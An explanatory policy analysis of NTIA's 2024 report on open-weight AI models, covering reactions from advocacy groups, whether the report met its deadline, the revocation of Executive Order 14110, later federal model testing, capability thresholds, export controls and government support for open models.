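Groups that had argued for openness were pleased with the report. Prem Trivedi, in the Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), praised its focus on marginal risk and its call to collect evidence. Mozilla, in *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*, welcomed the decision against restrictions and asked for more investment in open-source AI. Kevin Bankston of CDT told MeriTalk that the evidence for the benefits of openness was much clearer than the evidence for any new risks. The AI Alliance, led by Meta and IBM, also approved.

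Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge called the recommendation to preserve openness "an important policy landmark". He also said that existing evidence did not support many of the arguments for restrictions. This is close to NTIA's finding, but it omits NTIA's conclusion that the evidence could not rule out restrictions either.

In September, Cody Venzke (2024) of the American Civil Liberties Union responded in *NTIA's Balanced Approach* to the charge that NTIA was just putting off a decision. He argued that the advice was more than "wait and see" because it called for the government to invest in staff and monitoring right away. He wanted lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI, such as discrimination in hiring, rather than the publication of weights.

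The arguments for firmer limits had come mainly during the consultation. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) had asked the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The think tank CNAS (2024) had stressed that users can easily remove safeguards and that release is irreversible, and NTIA agreed on both points. Responding to people who thought the risks very high, Davidson told Axios that nobody could yet measure the marginal risk of open systems very precisely, so the agency had chosen to "monitor, but not mandate". That does not settle the disagreement, because when a release is irreversible, being unable to measure the risk well is also a reason for caution. The Center for AI Policy had also recommended monitoring, so the two sides agreed on that.

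From the New World's *Doomsday Isn't Coming, But Politicization Might Be*, a newsletter article published on the day of the report, criticized it from the other direction. The article welcomed the report as a return to sanity but complained that NTIA had chosen the middle option over full support for open source. It also attacked the parameter threshold as having no clear scientific basis, a complaint that NTIA's own Llama example largely supports. It praised the appendix's attention to the difficulty of making a weapon, but questioned whether restricting information was always better than changing the supply chain. NTIA had argued that under a hands-off policy, the government would learn too little about the risks to respond if they grew.

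## Whether the report was on time and its advice was carried out

### Four days in July 2024

On 26 July 2024, the day of the deadline, the White House announced in a fact sheet that agencies had completed all the order's 270-day actions "on schedule". The fact sheet described NTIA's report as "Prepared and will soon release". NTIA published it on 30 July, four days after the deadline.

Section 4.6 required NTIA to submit the report to the President, who could have received it before the public did. Neither the White House nor NTIA (2024), in its press release of 30 July, gave a date for the submission. Axios reported on 26 July that the Commerce Department had "finalized" the report and that staff would brief Biden that afternoon on progress in carrying out the order. Axios did not report that anyone gave him the report at the briefing, though that would have been a natural time to do so.

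The best evidence that NTIA was on time is a fact sheet issued on the due date, in which the White House, which was to receive the report, declared the task complete. The case for calling it late rests on the wording. The order told NTIA to "submit" a report, but the White House described it as "prepared", so it may still have been at the Commerce Department. The same fact sheet described a different Commerce report, on AI-generated content, as "submitted". The White House also had an interest in claiming a perfect record. Three months later, its *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) again claimed that agencies had completed every action on schedule, "more than one hundred in all". It listed NTIA's report as "Released", still without a date.

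Researchers at Stanford University kept a public spreadsheet of the order's requirements, and they counted a task as implemented only if they found evidence beyond the White House's own fact sheets. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, listed both halves of Section 4.6 as due on 26 July, but it last updated the statuses on 18 June, and those two are blank. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* reports that the researchers could confirm 11 of the 21 tasks that the White House claimed as complete at 90 days, and 49 of 69 at 180 days. These figures are a reason not to treat a White House claim as proof, but they don't show that the claims were false, because an agency may well have done a task that outsiders cannot confirm.

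NTIA probably delivered the report by the 26 July deadline and published it on 30 July. If the deadline applied to publication, the report was four days late, but this had little practical effect because no later step in the order depended on it.

Meta's release of Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July mattered more to the subject. With 405 billion parameters, it was the company's largest open-weight model, and Meta presented it as a rival to the best closed ones. NTIA does not discuss it in the main text of the report, where the newest Llama model is the much smaller Llama 3 8B, so the report's comparison of open and closed models left out the most important new example. One of the latest sources in the endnotes is a Federal Trade Commission post of 10 July, which also suggests that NTIA had largely finished writing before the deadline.

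### The revocation

The administration that requested NTIA's advice had less than six months to act on it. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and 174 days after the report came out. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, gives the revocation date.

NTIA had finished both tasks in Section 4.6 before the order was revoked, so the revocation did not undo them. It also cancelled no duty to monitor open-weight models, because the order had never imposed one. Setting up the monitoring would have required the White House or Congress to assign it to someone.

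Three days later, Trump signed a new order (text on the legal site Counsel Stack) that told senior advisers to review all "actions taken pursuant to" Executive Order 14110 and to write an AI action plan. The wording is broad enough to cover NTIA's report, but the report only gives advice, so there is little in it to cancel.

### Testing

NTIA wanted the government to test the leading closed models to learn what open ones might soon be able to do. The government came closest to carrying out this part of the advice, but much of the work had started before the report appeared. By 26 July, the US AI Safety Institute had published draft guidelines to help developers prevent misuse of dual-use foundation models, and the Energy Department had expanded its facilities for testing AI. NTIA cited the institute's existing plan to test leading models before and after release.

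By the end of October 2024, according to the White House, the institute had begun testing major new models before release, under agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Energy Department had used its facilities to test whether models increased nuclear risks. The institute had also asked the public about the responsible development of AI models for chemistry and biology. That was a useful step for biological design tools, where closed models are a less reliable guide to what open ones will do.

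The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include all frontier companies. NTIA had asked for more openness, at least for tests of models whose developers planned to publish the weights.

The White House's October list of safety work contains no programme for open-weight models. Officials listed NTIA's report as completed under a different heading, "Harnessing AI for Good", although Biden had assigned it in the safety part of his order.

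Federal testing continued after the order was revoked. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that September the centre published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its weights. The evaluation found that DeepSeek's models trailed leading American models on most tests and were easier to misuse. NTIA had wanted the government to test open-weight models, but this testing came after their release, when the results could still be used to warn users but it was too late to keep the weights private.

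Trump returned to pre-release testing in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. It asks developers of the most advanced models to let the government examine a new system for 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could miss dangers if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if 30 days were too short.

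The briefing notes that some tasks in the new order resemble tasks in Biden's, but it does not trace the review to NTIA's report, and it lists no task for NTIA. It also does not explain how the review applies to open-weight models, where the timing matters most because nobody can take back weights once they are published.

### Thresholds and the runway

NTIA had proposed that officials choose indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each indicator and prepare possible responses. Executive Order 14409 partly does this for one risk, cyberattacks. The National Security Agency leads the work to develop a classified benchmarking process, which will determine from a model's cyber capabilities whether it is a "covered frontier model". Agencies had until 1 August 2026 to define that term.

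A score on such a benchmark is an indicator, and the cut-off is a threshold. But crossing it makes a model subject to a voluntary review, whereas NTIA wanted officials to have a set of possible restrictions and other measures ready. The benchmark also measures only what one model can do, so to work out the marginal risk of publishing its weights, officials would need to run the same tests on closed models and on open-weight models already available to download. Since the process is classified, outsiders may not be able to check whether anyone has made this comparison.

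Officials would also need to know how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. The DeepSeek evaluation provides some of the data, because the centre ran American and Chinese models on the same tests. To convert a gap in scores into months, someone has to find out when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's current score.

Officials might have little time to respond to a new danger, judging by the estimates that commenters gave NTIA in 2024. Stability AI had estimated that open models lagged GPT-3.5 by eight to ten months, and the Commerce Department took nine months to get from Biden's order to a published report. At that pace, a study would use up nearly all the available time before anyone had drafted a restriction. Testing models before release helps a little, because officials can learn of a new capability before the public does. They would still need a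 response ready, which is why NTIA wanted the thresholds and the responses settled in advance.

NTIA had warned that American restrictions would not remove a danger if other countries kept publishing comparable weights. If a Chinese developer is the first to release an open-weight model that matches a closed American one, the US government can accurately measure how long open models take to catch up and still have no power to stop the release.

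### Experts and money

The report praised the government's "AI Talent Surge", a hiring drive Biden had launched in the 2023 order, and advised continuing it. The White House counted more than 200 hires by July 2024 and more than 250 by the end of October. Those totals don't show how many of the hires could monitor open-weight models. The White House's examples of the hires' work included speeding up permits, advising on AI investments and writing policy for the government's use of AI.

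A national security memorandum of October 2024 probably did more to build the kind of capacity NTIA had in mind. In it, Biden made the AI Safety Institute the centre of the government's testing of advanced models. However, the memorandum concerned advanced AI in general and the 2023 order had already required it, so it cannot be attributed to NTIA's advice.

The 2026 order calls for the government to hire more cybersecurity specialists, but NTIA had also asked for social scientists and lawyers. Funding was also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relied on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the new AI and cybersecurity clearinghouse it was supposed to lead.

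### The power to restrict

NTIA had suggested that the government could use export-control law if it ever needed to restrict weights. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule under that law that controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, on the ground that restricting a model does little good when anyone can download a better one. This is close to NTIA's reasoning about marginal risk, and the exemption for published weights matches its advice. The report and the rule came from the same department, but that alone doesn't show that one led to the other. The rule had little practical effect because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, before companies had to comply with most of it.

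By July 2026 the government had used its powers more forcefully. According to the Congressional Research Service, it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

The suspension shows that the government can act against a closed model, but it is a poor precedent for open weights. Anthropic could turn off access because it controlled the model. If it had published the weights, every downloaded copy would have kept working despite an order to suspend access.

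Congress could create firmer powers. The Congressional Research Service cited two proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill, would require developers to have certain models evaluated before deployment, and a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covers transparency and security testing. The Service described neither as limiting the publication of weights. It suggested that Congress consider whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or to require tests before release.

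### Support for open models

The government took up NTIA's advice to encourage openness more readily than its advice to monitor. NTIA had named the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power, as a promising subsidy. The resource's pilot programme had supported more than 80 research teams by July 2024 and more than 150 by the end of October. But the pilot was already running when the report came out, so its growth is not good evidence of NTIA's influence.

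In July 2025, a year after NTIA's report, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which left the decision to publish weights to developers but called for the government to create a supportive environment for open models. The plan gave NTIA the new task of bringing interested parties together and helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open-weight models.

According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, summarised the AI Action Plan for a House committee in January 2026. He listed its three priorities as removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology, and did not include monitoring the risks of open-weight models.

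On open weights, the plan is closer to accepting or promoting openness, an option NTIA considered in 2024, than to the monitoring NTIA recommended. NTIA also favoured some promotion, but only alongside a programme that could detect when a class of models had become too dangerous to publish.
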